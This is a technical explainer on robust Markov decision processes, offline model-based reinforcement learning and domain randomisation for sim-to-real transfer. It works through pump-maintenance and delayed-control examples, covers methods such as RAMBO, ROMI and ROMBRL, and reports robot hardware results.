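Suppose a mechanic works on the pump whenever it is worn out and succeeds with probability q each hour. Pumps come with hard bearings, which seldom wear but are difficult to repair, or soft ones, which wear quickly but are easy to repair. The smallest rectangular set that contains both kinds also contains mixtures of them, such as a pump that wears quickly and is difficult to repair.

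| Pump | Chance of wear in a fast hour | Chance of repair per hour | Value of always running fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bearings | 10% | 10% | 13.6 |
| Soft bearings | 50% | 90% | 13.4 |
| Worst mixture | 50% | 10% | 5.9 |

For the last row, let V be the value of a sound pump and W that of a worn one. Then W = 0.9 × (0.1V + 0.9W), which gives W = 0.47V, and V = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5V + 0.5W) gives V = 5.9. Running slow is worth 10, so the robust policy runs slow, even though running fast would earn at least 13.4 on either pump that exists. The policy gives up at least a quarter of the return to guard against a pump that does not exist.

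One remedy is to plan against only the two real pumps. This is easy with two models and one policy to check, but Wiesemann and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, so there is almost certainly no efficient algorithm that works for all of them. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that an equation of this kind can solve the problem in general only for rectangular sets.

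The definition of "rectangular" in that result includes a weaker version, s-rectangularity, in which nature's choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If nature can set the probabilities for each action separately, both actions lead to the bad state and every policy earns 0. If the actions share one unknown p, a policy that tosses a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, and earns 2.4 at γ = 0.9. The best robust policy may therefore have to be random, which Grand-Clément notes can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance in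 health care.

Other researchers give up the equation to keep the tighter set. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, note that the sets that make best use of limited data are often not rectangular, and search for policies with gradient methods.

Rectangularity also lets nature choose again at every visit to a state, although a real pump's chance of wear is usually the same from one hour to the next. This doesn't weaken the guarantee. Iyengar proved that a policy that follows a fixed rule has the same worst case whether nature's choice is fixed or changing. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that using past observations can't raise the guaranteed return in the discounted problem without a time limit. Past observations can still raise the actual return when the real model is better than the worst one.

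### A range of parameters and the delay

The simplest uncertainty set is a range for each parameter. In the control system x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t), suppose b lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the policy is u = −kx. Each step multiplies x by 1.2 − bk. The worst case is at one end of the range, where the factor has size 1.2 − 0.8k (for b = 0.8) or 1.2k − 1.2 (for b = 1.2). Raising k reduces the first expression and increases the second, so the best k makes them equal. That gives k = 1.2 and a worst-case factor of size 0.24.

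For a range from 1 − w to 1 + w, the two ends again give the same factor at k = 1.2, which is now 1.2w. Widening the range weakens the guarantee but doesn't change the policy. When w is above 0.83, no gain stabilises every system in the range.

If the real system has the one-step delay, every gain of 1 or more is unstable, so the robust policy diverges exactly as the ordinary one did, however much uncertainty about b the engineer allows for. A lopsided range can help by luck, though. If b may lie between 0.8 and 1.8, the robust gain is 0.92, which is stable on the delayed system, but the average x² is 11, about twice what the operators achieved.

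Adding the delayed system to the set works much better. Suppose 𝒰 contains just two models, one with an immediate push and one with a delayed push, both with b = 1. The gain with the best worst-case performance is 0.58. The average x² is 3.6 if the push is delayed and 1.6 if it is immediate, compared with 1.0 in the immediate case for the policy that assumes no delay. That increase is modest, but the approach requires the engineer to have thought of the delay.

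### Balls around a nominal model

An engineer who doesn't know what form the error takes can start from one nominal model q, usually the best fit to the data, and include in the set every distribution within some distance of it. The set is then a ball around q, and the distance measure determines which errors it covers. In the table, the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest state values, and L is the steepest slope of the value function.

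| Set around q | Largest fall in the average next value | Transitions that q calls impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most ε | ε × spread | allowed, with probability up to ε |
| KL(p ‖ q) at most t | √(t/2) × spread | excluded |
| Chi-squared distance at most t | √(t × variance of the next value) | excluded |
| Wasserstein distance at most ξ | L × ξ | allowed if they are close to likely ones |

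Iyengar favours KL and related sets because their size can be set from the data. If the log contains n samples of a state and action, 2n times the divergence between the true and estimated distributions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so a 95% confidence level determines the radius. He advises against sets based on other common norms because they lack this statistical basis. Nilim and El Ghaoui criticise separate intervals for each transition probability on similar grounds, and warn that these intervals can lead to very conservative policies.

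The direction of the KL divergence matters. In the log with three lucky fast hours, the estimated chance of wear is zero. KL(p ‖ q) is then infinite for any p that allows wear, so the ball contains only the faulty model, and the robust policy runs the pump fast at every confidence level. Nilim and El Ghaoui also use the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which admits every distribution that makes the data reasonably probable. For three hours without wear, the 95% region is −log(1 − p) ≤ 3.84/6, where p is now the chance of wear, so p can be as high as 47%. Running fast then earns only 3.8 in the worst case, and the robust policy runs slow. (The radius is a large-sample approximation, and the exact bound, 63%, is higher still.)

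Excluding transitions that are impossible under the nominal model can also be useful. Suppose the log has 10,000 fast hours and shows a 2% chance of wear, but the policy will control a pump of another make whose chance of wear when running fast is 50%. A total-variation ball of the same radius around every state and action includes models in which a slow pump also wears out, and running fast remains the better choice in the worst case at any radius. In a KL ball, running slow stays safe because the nominal model never wears out a slow pump, while the worst-case chance of wear when running fast rises with the radius. At any radius above 0.10, that chance exceeds one in nine, the point at which running slow becomes better, and the policy correctly switches to slow. The KL ball assumes that the new make is no more likely than the old one to fail when it runs slow, which the log can't confirm.

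A KL ball gives limited protection against the delay. With a random disturbance of variance 1, the delay shifts the mean of the next state by d, the difference between the last two pushes, which gives a divergence of d²/2. A ball of radius t therefore contains the delayed system as long as successive pushes differ by less than √(2t). But with the same radius in every state, the best push still aims straight at the target, so the gain is still 1.2. On the delayed system, this gain makes the pushes swing more and more widely until the system is outside the ball and the guarantee no longer applies.

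Wasserstein distance suits physical systems, where a model's predictions are usually close but not exact, because it stays small when the error is small. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* uses this distance in a simple rule that replaces the value of each predicted state with the lowest value within a distance ξ of it. The rule is exact if ξ limits how far any part of the probability can move. If ξ limits only the average distance, the worst-case model can also move a small amount of probability a long way, which the rule does not account for.

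### Penalties as soft robustness

MOPO's reward penalty is closely related to a robust Markov decision process. Suppose the set at each state and action is a total-variation ball of radius u(s, a). According to the table, the worst case lowers the value of an action by at most γ × u × spread. MOPO subtracts λu with λ = γc, where c is the largest value any state could have. The spread can't exceed c, so MOPO's penalised return is a lower bound on the robust return for the same u.

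In the pump example, a sound pump is worth 10 under the slow policy and a worn one is worth 0, so the spread is 10, while c is 20. With u = ½, robust planning subtracts 4.5 from the value of running fast, and MOPO subtracts 9. Robust planning therefore switches to fast after 26 hours without wear, as soon as the data justify it, while MOPO switches after 53.

Instead of confining nature to a ball, an engineer can allow any distribution and charge a price β for each unit of KL divergence from the nominal model. This is soft robustness. The worst case then has a closed form, which also appears inside Iyengar's calculation for the KL ball:

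min over p of [ E_p V + β KL(p ‖ q) ] = −β log E_q exp(−V/β)

The minimising p multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V/β) and rescales, so bad outcomes become more likely. Suppose the nominal chance of wear is 10%, a sound pump is worth 10, a worn one is worth 0, and β is 10. The worst case raises the chance of wear to 23%, and the average next value falls from 9 to 8.4 after adding back the KL penalty. Running fast is slightly better than running slow in the nominal model but slightly worse with this adjustment. A small β gives a cautious policy, and a very large one recovers the nominal model. Like the KL ball, the formula has no effect if the nominal chance of wear is zero.

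### Learning the worst model from a log

Dann and colleagues object that robust planning needs a set defined in advance, and an engineer with only a log doesn't have one. In 2021, Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun proposed building the set from the log. Their set contains every model whose predictions, averaged over the logged states and actions, stay within a distance ξ of the maximum-likelihood model's. Because the limit applies only to logged steps, models in the set can predict anything where there are no data. A policy that goes there gets a low worst-case return, and no one has to estimate the uncertainty.

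RAMBO, published by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes in 2022, made this practical. It alternates between improving the policy on rollouts and adjusting the model to solve

max over π, min over P̂ of [ λ V_π(P̂) − average over the log of log P̂(s′ | s, a) ]

The first term pushes the model towards predictions that lower the policy's value, and the second keeps it consistent with the logged data. The weight λ balances the two, and the original implementation sets it to 0.0003. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* tested other weights on the cheetah's mix of expert and mediocre data. Weights from 0 to 0.005 gave about the same value estimates, so the adversarial term had little effect in that range. At 0.05 the estimates became extremely negative, and at 0.1 training collapsed.

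The paper's method, ROMI, replaces that term with a value-aware loss. This loss trains the model to predict next states whose value matches the lowest value within distance ξ of the logged next state. Training on values alone made multi-step predictions worse, so ROMI fits the model by weighted maximum likelihood and uses the value-aware loss only to choose the weights. Training stayed stable for every ξ from 0.01 to 10, and larger ξ gave lower value estimates, as expected. The engineer still has to pick ξ before training.

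Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute RAMBO's weakness to its alternating updates, which treat the policy and model as fixed in turn even though the worst model depends on the policy. Their method, ROMBRL, treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower, so each policy update accounts for how the worst model will change in response. It also adjusts λ during training to keep the model inside a KL set. The divergence is measured from the fitted model to the candidate, which allows candidates to include transitions that have zero probability under the fitted model. On one Walker2d dataset, plain alternation did worst, accounting for the model's response helped slightly, and also accounting for the change in λ gave most of the gain.

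*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents robust regularised policy iteration (RRPI), which trains an ensemble of models and then keeps them fixed. Each value update uses whichever member predicts the lowest value for that state and action. The set is therefore rectangular, so the worst case can combine different members at different steps. The method also keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Using a random member instead of the worst lowered scores on all 18 datasets, by 1% to 72%, and made them vary more across runs.

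The table gives average scores on the scale where 100 is an expert.

| Test | Robust method | RAMBO | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 D4RL datasets | ROMI 79.5 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| 9 NeoRL datasets | ROMI 52.5 | 42.5 | 51.8 |
| 18 D4RL datasets | RRPI 89.1 | 68.0 | 88.2 |
| 9 D4RL datasets | ROMBRL 92.8 | 82.7 | 95.9 |
| The same 9, with noise in the test environment | ROMBRL 93.4 | 66.0 | 85.3 |

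All three methods clearly beat RAMBO, but without noise they are about level with the best alternatives. This is expected when the test environment is the simulator that produced the log, because the worst case never happens. The noise test is more relevant. When Chen and colleagues added random errors of 5% to each change of state, ROMBRL lost nothing, while the best alternative lost 11%. They also tested three tracking tasks in a learned simulator of the DIII-D tokamak, again with noise. ROMBRL's average error was 47, against 68 for the best alternative and 168 for RAMBO, whose results varied widely between runs. RAMBO did poorly in both tests, so optimising for a worst case doesn't by itself produce a robust policy. However, the noise averages zero, so these tests don't include a wrong parameter or a delay.

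### How much data the guarantee needs

Chen and colleagues also bound how far the trained policy can fall short of any comparison policy π. If the true model is in the set, the shortfall is, with high probability, at most

√C / (1 − γ)² × √( 4ε + c(√(ℓ/N) + ℓ/N) )

Here N is the number of logged steps, ε is the radius of the set, c is a constant, and ℓ grows with the logarithm of the number of models in the set. The coverage coefficient C depends only on how well the log covers what π does. The log needn't cover what the trained policy does, although it must in Ross and Bagnell's Batch procedure.

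Even if ε shrinks quickly, the bound falls only with the fourth root of N, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. With γ = 0.99 and C and c both equal to 1, the log needs more than 100 million steps before the bound drops below 100, the largest possible return. The radius is also a problem for continuous states, because the ε that ensures the set contains the true model grows with the number of distinct state-action pairs in the log, divided by N. In a robot's log nearly every pair is distinct, so this ratio stays near 1 however long the log becomes.

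These sets are meant to contain the environment that produced the log, and they can shrink as data accumulate. Distributionally robust offline learning also trains from a log, but it chooses the radius of its set to cover the difference between that environment and the target. The radius stays fixed because logged data can't be used to determine how different the target will be. RFQI, a 2022 method by Panaganti and colleagues, builds the worst case over such a set into its value estimates without a dynamics model. It averaged 31 on Chen and colleagues' 12 noisy D4RL datasets, where ROMBRL averaged 78.

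A set built from the log also inherits any structural error in the fitted model. In the delay example, the operators' log gives a fitted b of 0.88. Suppose the set contains every model of the same form whose b is close enough to 0.88 in KL divergence. This range is symmetric around 0.88, so the worst-case gain is 1.2/0.88, or 1.36, the same unstable gain that ordinary training chose. Changing the radius doesn't change this result, as long as some gain can stabilise the whole range.

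## Training across randomised models

Worst-case planning judges a policy by the one model in the set that suits it least. Domain randomisation judges it by its average over all of them. The engineer chooses a probability distribution p over the simulator's parameters ξ and looks for

the policy π that maximises E over ξ from p of [ J(π; ξ) ]

where J(π; ξ) is the return of π in the simulator with parameters ξ. The training loop changes in only one place. Before each rollout, the program draws new parameters from p, and it usually keeps them fixed until the rollout ends. The policy never sees the values.

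Suppose the engineer thinks the pump's chance of wear in a fast hour is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1% and 20%. Running slow earns 10 whatever the chance is. Running fast earns 11.0 on average over the range, but only 7.1 at the bad end. Domain randomisation therefore runs the pump fast, and worst-case planning runs it slow. Running fast earns more on average if the engineer has the range and its weights right, but it earns 2.9 less than running slow if the chance of wear turns out to be 20%.

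*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a review of 232 works, describes one compromise between the two, a 2017 method called EPOpt that trains for the best average over only the worst share of the simulators. For the pump, averaging over the worse half of the range is enough to switch the choice back to slow, because running fast earns 8.5 there.

A policy that depends only on the current state has to use the same rule in every simulator, but a policy with memory can infer which simulator it is in and adjust its rule. The next section covers policies with memory, and the examples here don't use memory unless stated otherwise.

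### Randomising the wrong parameter

In the control system, the policy u = −kx multiplies x by 1.2 − bk at each step. If b is random, the average square of this factor is

1.44 − 2.4k E[b] + k² E[b²], which is smallest at k = 1.2 E[b] / E[b²].

When b is uniform between 0.8 and 1.2, E[b] is 1 and E[b²] is 1.013, so the gain is 1.18. The system with the one-step delay needs a gain below 1, so this policy diverges on it, almost as fast as the gain of 1.2 did. When b is uniform between 0.8 and 3, the averages are 1.9 and 4.01. The gain falls to 0.57, and the delayed system settles. (Minimising the long-run average of x² instead of the next step's error gives 0.59.)

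The table compares these policies with two trained on a mixture of immediate and delayed simulators. The last two columns give the average x² on a real system with b = 1 and a random disturbance of variance 1.

| Training simulators | Gain | Immediate push | Delayed push |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 only | 1.20 | 1.00 | grows without limit |
| b from 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.18 | 1.00 | grows without limit |
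| b from 0.8 to 3 | 0.57 | 1.66 | 3.56 |
| b = 1, delay in half of them | 0.63 | 1.47 | 3.63 |
| b = 1, delay in one of twenty | 0.81 | 1.18 | 5.2 |

None of the simulators in the third row has a delay, so the policy copes with one by luck. A large gain overshoots when pushes are strong, so training favours a small gain, which a delayed system also needs. A range that extends mostly downwards, from 0.3 to 1.2, gives a gain of 1.43, which is worse than no randomisation. A range that widens equally in both directions has to reach about 78% either side of 1 before the gain drops below 1, and the delayed system then only just settles.

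For a uniform range, the worst-case gain is 1.2/E[b]. The averaged gain is never larger, because E[b²] is at least the square of E[b]. Averaging therefore gives gentler control here than worst-case planning, although it is usually the bolder approach.

Randomising the delay itself is more reliable. Including a delay in even one in twenty simulators is enough to keep the gain below 1, because an unstable system has an unlimited long-run cost. Engineers who suspect a delay can do this easily. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), which describes a robot built like a small bicycle, lists actuation delay among the quantities its builders randomised, along with mass, friction, the centre of mass and motor strength.

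### How engineers set the ranges

Most engineers choose the ranges by hand. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a later project with the same robot, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues varied friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.2, mass by 10% and the centre of mass by 3 cm, and gave the simulated robot random shoves of up to 0.6 m/s. They randomised far fewer parameters than in the earlier project but over wider ranges, which made tuning more manageable. Randomising actuator gains brought no clear benefit.

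The shape of the distribution matters too. Static friction can't be lower than dynamic friction, so the standard software draws both from the same range and clips the dynamic value to the static one if it is higher. If both draws are uniform, the two values are equal on half of all simulated surfaces. Jenelten and colleagues instead draw the dynamic value first, then the static value from the part of the range above it.

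Automatic domain randomisation sets the width of the ranges by rule. Training starts with narrow ranges, which the program widens whenever the policy meets a performance target. *Physical AI* notes that this also gives the policy a curriculum, since hard cases appear only once it can handle the easy ones. But the rule depends only on performance in the simulator, so the ranges stop widening when the policy stops meeting the target, wherever the real parameters lie. In the control system, a range centred on 1 would stop widening before it reached 83% either side, the most that any single gain can handle, whether or not the real system had a delay.

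Two other methods fit the distribution to the real system, so the training is no longer strictly offline. He and Xu describe both:

- SimOpt (2019) adjusts the distribution until simulated rollouts match real trajectories. It needs no reward measurements from the real system.
- BayRn (2021) treats the real return as an unknown function of the distribution's settings. It tries a setting by training a policy with it and measuring that policy's return on the real system, and uses the results so far to choose the next setting.

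Matching trajectories and searching on real return can give very different results when the simulator has the wrong form. If the engineer matches the operators' trajectories on the delayed system step by step, the distribution gathers around b = 0.88, the best-fitting wrong value, and training again produces the unstable gain of 1.36. A search based on real return could settle on a narrow range around b = 2.07, which is wrong by a factor of two but produces a gain of 0.58, the best fixed gain for the delayed system. However, the search requires running bad policies on the real machine.

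Language models can also propose the randomisation ranges. In DrEureka (2024), a language model writes both the reward and the randomisation settings. He and Xu report that DrEureka matched human-designed pipelines and got a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. They consider it an open question whether this works for safety-critical choices.

### What the theory requires

Maximising the average return across simulators limits a policy's regret in the target if one of the simulators matches the target exactly. A policy's regret in a simulator is the best possible return there minus the return the policy earns. The best returns don't depend on the policy, so maximising the average return also minimises the average regret. Regret is never negative, so with M equally likely simulators, the regret in the target is at most M times the average regret.

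For example, suppose the pump's chance of wear is either 5% or 50%, with equal probability. The policy that runs slow has a regret of 3.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. The average is 1.9, and twice that is 3.8, so the bound is exact here. Adding simulators reduces the weight on the one that matters, which weakens the guarantee unless the average regret falls enough to compensate.

Like the worst-case guarantee, the argument needs the target to be in the set. With a continuous range of parameters, the probability of an exact match is zero, so the theory must also assume that similar parameters give similar returns. For a finite set, it can assume that the simulators differ enough for a policy with memory to tell them apart. Xu and Tran (2026) note in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* that the 2021 analysis by Chen, Hu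 and colleagues depends on such assumptions. To their knowledge, every published bound of this type also requires at least a finite set of actions. Most robots, however, choose from a continuous range of voltages or torques.

Linear systems with quadratic costs allow stronger results. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, study the policy u = −Kx on x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise, where A and B are random. At each step, their algorithm draws a new batch of systems and moves K down the average gradient of their costs. They prove that the average cost of K approaches the lowest possible value, even though the cost is not convex in K and gradient methods could in general get stuck.

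The proof requires a starting K that already stabilises every system in the set, and the set must be tiny. For the control system with cost x² + u² and b near 1, the condition allows a range for b about 0.0000002 wide, compared with 0.4 for the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments are more encouraging. For the same amount of computation, drawing new systems at every step gave better and less variable controllers than optimising over a fixed sample.

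### A hidden parameter that keeps changing

Randomisation teaches a policy to cope with unknown parameters only if the policy doesn't receive the drawn values. A policy given b in training would learn to push by exactly 1.2/b of the error, a rule it couldn't apply on a real system where b is unknown. Privileged information can still be used in training. The bicycle robot's value network, which only helps to train the policy, receives quantities that the policy never gets, such as the robot's exact velocity.

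A policy with memory can uncover a hidden value for itself. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, show that this can undo the robustness that randomisation was meant to provide. Their simplest example is an investor who observes a sequence of returns, each normally distributed with an unknown mean, the drift, and a known variance σ². In training, the program draws the drift once per rollout from a normal distribution with variance τ². After t returns, the investor's remaining uncertainty about the drift has variance

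v = 1 / (1/τ² + t/σ²)

and for the utility function in the example the best position is the estimated drift divided by λ(σ² + v), where λ measures risk aversion. If τ is a tenth of σ, the variance v halves after 100 returns and falls to a tenth after 900. The policy learns in training that it can trust its own estimate more and more. For any parameter that stays fixed during a rollout, the expected variance of what the policy doesn't know can never rise.

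Training a policy only on fixed drifts is a mistake if the real drift can change. Mueller and colleagues tested a switch from a high drift to a low one midway through. The policy trained on fixed drifts weighted all past returns equally, so its estimate was still about midway between the high and low drifts when as many returns had arrived after the switch as before it. A second policy, trained in a simulator where the drift wandered from step to step, gave older returns less weight. It was slightly behind until the switch, but then cut its position much sooner and finished with substantially higher utility.

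They call the property they want stationary ambiguity. At each time, the observations so far imply a probability distribution over the hidden parameter, which should vary with events but not narrow systematically as time passes. To approximate this, they use a simulator in which the statistics of the hidden parameter and observations don't change over time, and they give the policy warm-up observations before its first decision. In a large test on hedging, where a bank trades to offset the risk of a financial contract, policies trained this way did better on real market data than policies trained on fixed draws.

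The investor's trades don't affect the returns in these problems, whereas a robot's actions change its own state, so the results may not apply directly to robots. But a robot's parameters also change over time. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, material fatigue and temperature among the effects that simulators usually leave out, and these change a robot's stiffness and vibrations during its working life. A policy trained on one friction value per rollout is never trained on friction that changes during a rollout. Letting the parameter drift in simulation helps, though a policy trained that way does somewhat worse when the real parameter stays constant.

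### Results on hardware

In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. According to He and Xu, it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A year later, Peng and colleagues randomised the mass, friction, damping and latency of a simulated robot arm, and the policy trained in that simulation pushed objects with the real arm without further training. OpenAI then combined visual and physical randomisation to train a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to reorient objects. In 2019, the same approach extended to handling a Rubik's Cube, with randomisation ranges that grew automatically.

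In 2018, Jie Tan and colleagues found that randomising the dynamics alone wasn't enough to transfer a policy from simulation to their four-legged robot. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the actuators, the motors that drive the legs, and then randomise only what remained uncertain. We would expect this from the delay example, where randomising b helps only by accident if the model omits how the push takes effect.

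More recently, Jenelten and colleagues trained one policy for the bicycle robot with randomised physics and sensor noise, and another without either. In simulation the two policies survived about equally often, and the randomised one was slightly faster, at 2.7 m/s against 2.6. On the physical robot, policies trained without randomisation vibrated violently and fell at once. Testing in a simulator with the same physics as the training one could not have revealed this difference. The experiment removed the randomisation and the noise together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

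The full system later rode 946 m of a Zurich mountain-bike trail in six runs, averaging 3.26 m/s, but it was far from reliable. In 67 runs that the researchers analysed, 20 failures came from wheels slipping on gravel, even though the researchers had tried to choose conservative friction ranges. Another 23 came from leaving the trail, 14 from hitting narrow obstacles such as roots, and 10 from errors in the robot's map of the ground. Many of the obstacles were too small for the map to represent, so no choice of friction range would have allowed the policy to detect them.

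Xu and Tran compared randomisation ranges on a cart that must swing a hinged pole upright by moving back and forth. They trained their first policy without randomisation. On the real cart, it made the motor voltage jump from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds and broke a plastic wheel within two seconds. They added a filter that smooths the voltage, then trained policies with three randomisation schemes. In each scheme, the ranges grew from zero to full width early in training.

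| Randomised parameters | Width | Average reward in clean simulation | Simulated successes with severe noise | Real cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three motor constants | ±5% | −1,371 | 100 of 100 | worked |
| The same three and hinge friction | ±10% | −1,329 | 88 of 100 | failed |
| All physical parameters | ±10% | −1,331 | 88 of 100 | failed |

The only scheme that worked had the narrowest ranges and the lowest reward in clean simulation. It was also the only one that never failed in noisy simulation, so a harder simulated test would have identified it. Xu and Tran also trained a policy with the same ±10% ranges from the start instead of growing them. It earned about −915 in clean simulation, the best reward of all, but never swung the pole up.

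The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of range width, because the number of parameters changed too, and Xu and Tran call their experiments a limited campaign. Their model was also unusually accurate. A balancing policy trained without randomisation had already worked on the same cart, so wider ranges had little uncertainty to cover.

He and Xu graded the evidence behind 185 claims about transfer in robotics, 43 of them from simulation to reality. Of these, 34 rest on a comparison that isolates the thing transferred, but only three also report the number of trials or seeds and the spread of results. They found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims. One person did most of the grading, on a hand-picked set of papers, so the proportions describe that set rather than the whole field. Still, it is hard to tell how far most published gains from randomisation would be reproduced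 in another laboratory.

### The cost of wide ranges

Many engineers consider wider randomisation ranges safer, and they often are when real conditions vary. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It randomised the background, lighting, distracting objects, table height and camera position. Each factor helped on its own, camera position and table height most, and randomising all of them gave the best results on the real robots. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), removing the randomisation of either soil or obstacle properties cut success in a simulated test to below 70%, and removing camera randomisation cut it to about 80%.

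Mostly these are cases where the target varied in the same ways as the training simulators. When it doesn't, the extra range costs performance. *ARSTAG* (2026) measures both effects on a simulated robot that picks up a screw, using a policy trained on demonstrations:

| Factor left out of training | Success with that factor fixed | Success with that factor varying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 77.5% |
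| Table and robot geometry | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Background | 87.5% | 0.0% |

Randomising the background lowers performance by 15 points if the background never changes, but if it does change, the robot works with randomisation and fails without it. Randomising geometry also lowers performance by 15 points if the geometry never changes, but raises it by only 7.5 if it does. Whether to randomise either one depends on how likely it is to change in the target environment.

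Randomisation ranges can also be too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges by how closely a walking humanoid follows a commanded forward speed. The typical error was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ranges and 0.27 m/s with wide ranges.

The control system has the same trade-off. Using a range of 0.8 to 3 for b keeps the system stable when there is a delay, but raises the average x² from 1.00 to 1.66 when there is none. A similar trade-off may have made the bicycle robot slower. A policy trained on a digital copy of the upper half of the Zurich trail averaged 5.57 m/s in simulation and never failed. The policy that rode the real trail was trained on 46 km of randomised synthetic trails and was much slower. Jenelten and colleagues attribute part of the difference to specialisation,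 though they never ran the specialised policy on the real trail and expected it to fail there.

For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics and the actuators' behaviour as accurately as practical, then randomising only around what remains uncertain. The tests should include the nominal robot as well as parameter values and delays left out of training. Tan and colleagues also measured before randomising with their four-legged robot.

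Some model errors are too large for randomisation to cover, however wide the range. In 2018, Jan Matas and colleagues trained a robot arm to handle cloth in simulation, randomising both its appearance and its physics, and ran the policy on a real arm without further training. A review by He and Xu gives a success rate of about 90% on the easiest task, but only 47% for hanging the cloth and 40% for folding it diagonally. They conclude that the gross motion transferred but the behaviour of the material did not. Of the approaches in the cloth studies they reviewed, heavier randomisation did the least to narrow the gap between simulation and reality.

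## Policies that adapt after deployment

A policy with memory can do better than any single rule because it can find out which system it is controlling. Suppose a push in the control system may act either at once or a step late. The best single gain for both cases gives an average x² of 1.6 if the push is immediate and 3.6 if it is delayed, but a controller that knew which system it faced could reach 1.00 and 2.44. (In the delayed case, part of the improvement comes simply from remembering the last push.)

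The policy can learn from its own observations which model is true. Each step adds an average of d²/2 to the log-odds of the true model, where d is the difference between the last two pushes. Once the policy pushes as hard as the best controllers do, the odds typically grow at least fourfold per step, so a few steps are enough to identify the right controller.

### Planning over beliefs

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process makes this kind of learning part of the decision problem. Michael Duff developed the idea in a 2002 thesis. The policy keeps a belief b, which gives the probability of each candidate model M, and treats the pair (s, b) as the state. Bellman's equation becomes

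V(s, b) = max over a of Σ over M of b(M) × [ R_M(s, a) + γ · E V(s′, b′) ]

where the average E is over next states s′ from model M. Bayes' rule supplies the next belief: b′(M) is proportional to b(M) × P_M(s′ | s, a). An action now matters both for its reward and for what its outcome reveals, so the best policy sometimes accepts a lower reward for the sake of information.

Adaptation helps when a policy can learn with little risk and recover from a bad trial, but often the trial loses more reward than the information adds. Suppose the pump's chance of wear in a fast hour is either 5% or 50%, with equal probability. One fast hour without wear would raise the belief in the 5% pump from 50% to 66%, and running fast is the better choice once that belief exceeds 63%. But the trial hour has a 27.5% chance of wearing out the pump. A policy that starts fast earns an average reward of 8.7, compared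 with 10 for running slow, so the Bayes-adaptive policy runs slow forever and its memory doesn't help. If a free vibration sensor revealed the pump's type before the first hour, the average would rise to 11.9.

### The argument that offline learners should adapt

The candidate models can come from a log instead of an engineer's list. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that a log leaves parts of the environment unknown, so several different models can fit it.

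1. A finite log rarely identifies the environment. Many decision processes agree on the logged states and actions and differ elsewhere.
2. A prior over decision processes, combined with the log, gives a posterior distribution over them.
3. The best policy is the one with the highest return on average over this posterior.
4. That average equals the policy's return in a partially observable problem. At the start of each episode, chance draws an environment M from the posterior and keeps it fixed. The policy observes the state s but never M. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the epistemic POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process.
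5. In a partially observable problem, the best policy generally depends on the history, through the belief that the history supports.

The best offline policy is generally adaptive, even though it can fully observe the real environment's state. The epistemic POMDP and the Bayes-adaptive process describe the same problem, but the first treats M as hidden and the second includes the belief about M in the state.

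Ghosh and colleagues also show that the loss from not adapting can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a policy starts in the middle of a corridor, n steps from each end, and must find the exit in as few steps as possible. The logged data doesn't show which end has the exit. A policy with memory can walk to one end and, if there is no exit, walk back to the other. This takes n or 3n steps, and 2n on average. A policy that depends only on its current position has no record of having tried one end, so it has to move partly at random and takes at least n²/2 steps on average. With n = 100, that is at least 5,000 steps instead of 200.

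Steps 4 and 5 are mathematics, and few people would dispute step 1. Step 3 is a choice, and an engineer who wants the highest guaranteed return can reject it. For rectangular uncertainty sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that past observations can't raise that guarantee. Step 2 is riskier than it looks, because the posterior is useful only if it gives some probability to an environment like the real one. The conclusion also doesn't establish how much adaptation gains, which is zero for the pump and very large for the corridor.

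### An arm the log never tried

Ni and colleagues, who developed the long-rollout method described earlier, use a simpler example. A policy has 100 pulls on a two-armed machine. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability p, and the log contains only pulls of arm 0. An ensemble of reward models fitted to this log disagrees about ten times as much on arm 1 as on arm 0. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the policy always pulls arm 0 and earns a total reward of 50 on average, whatever p is.

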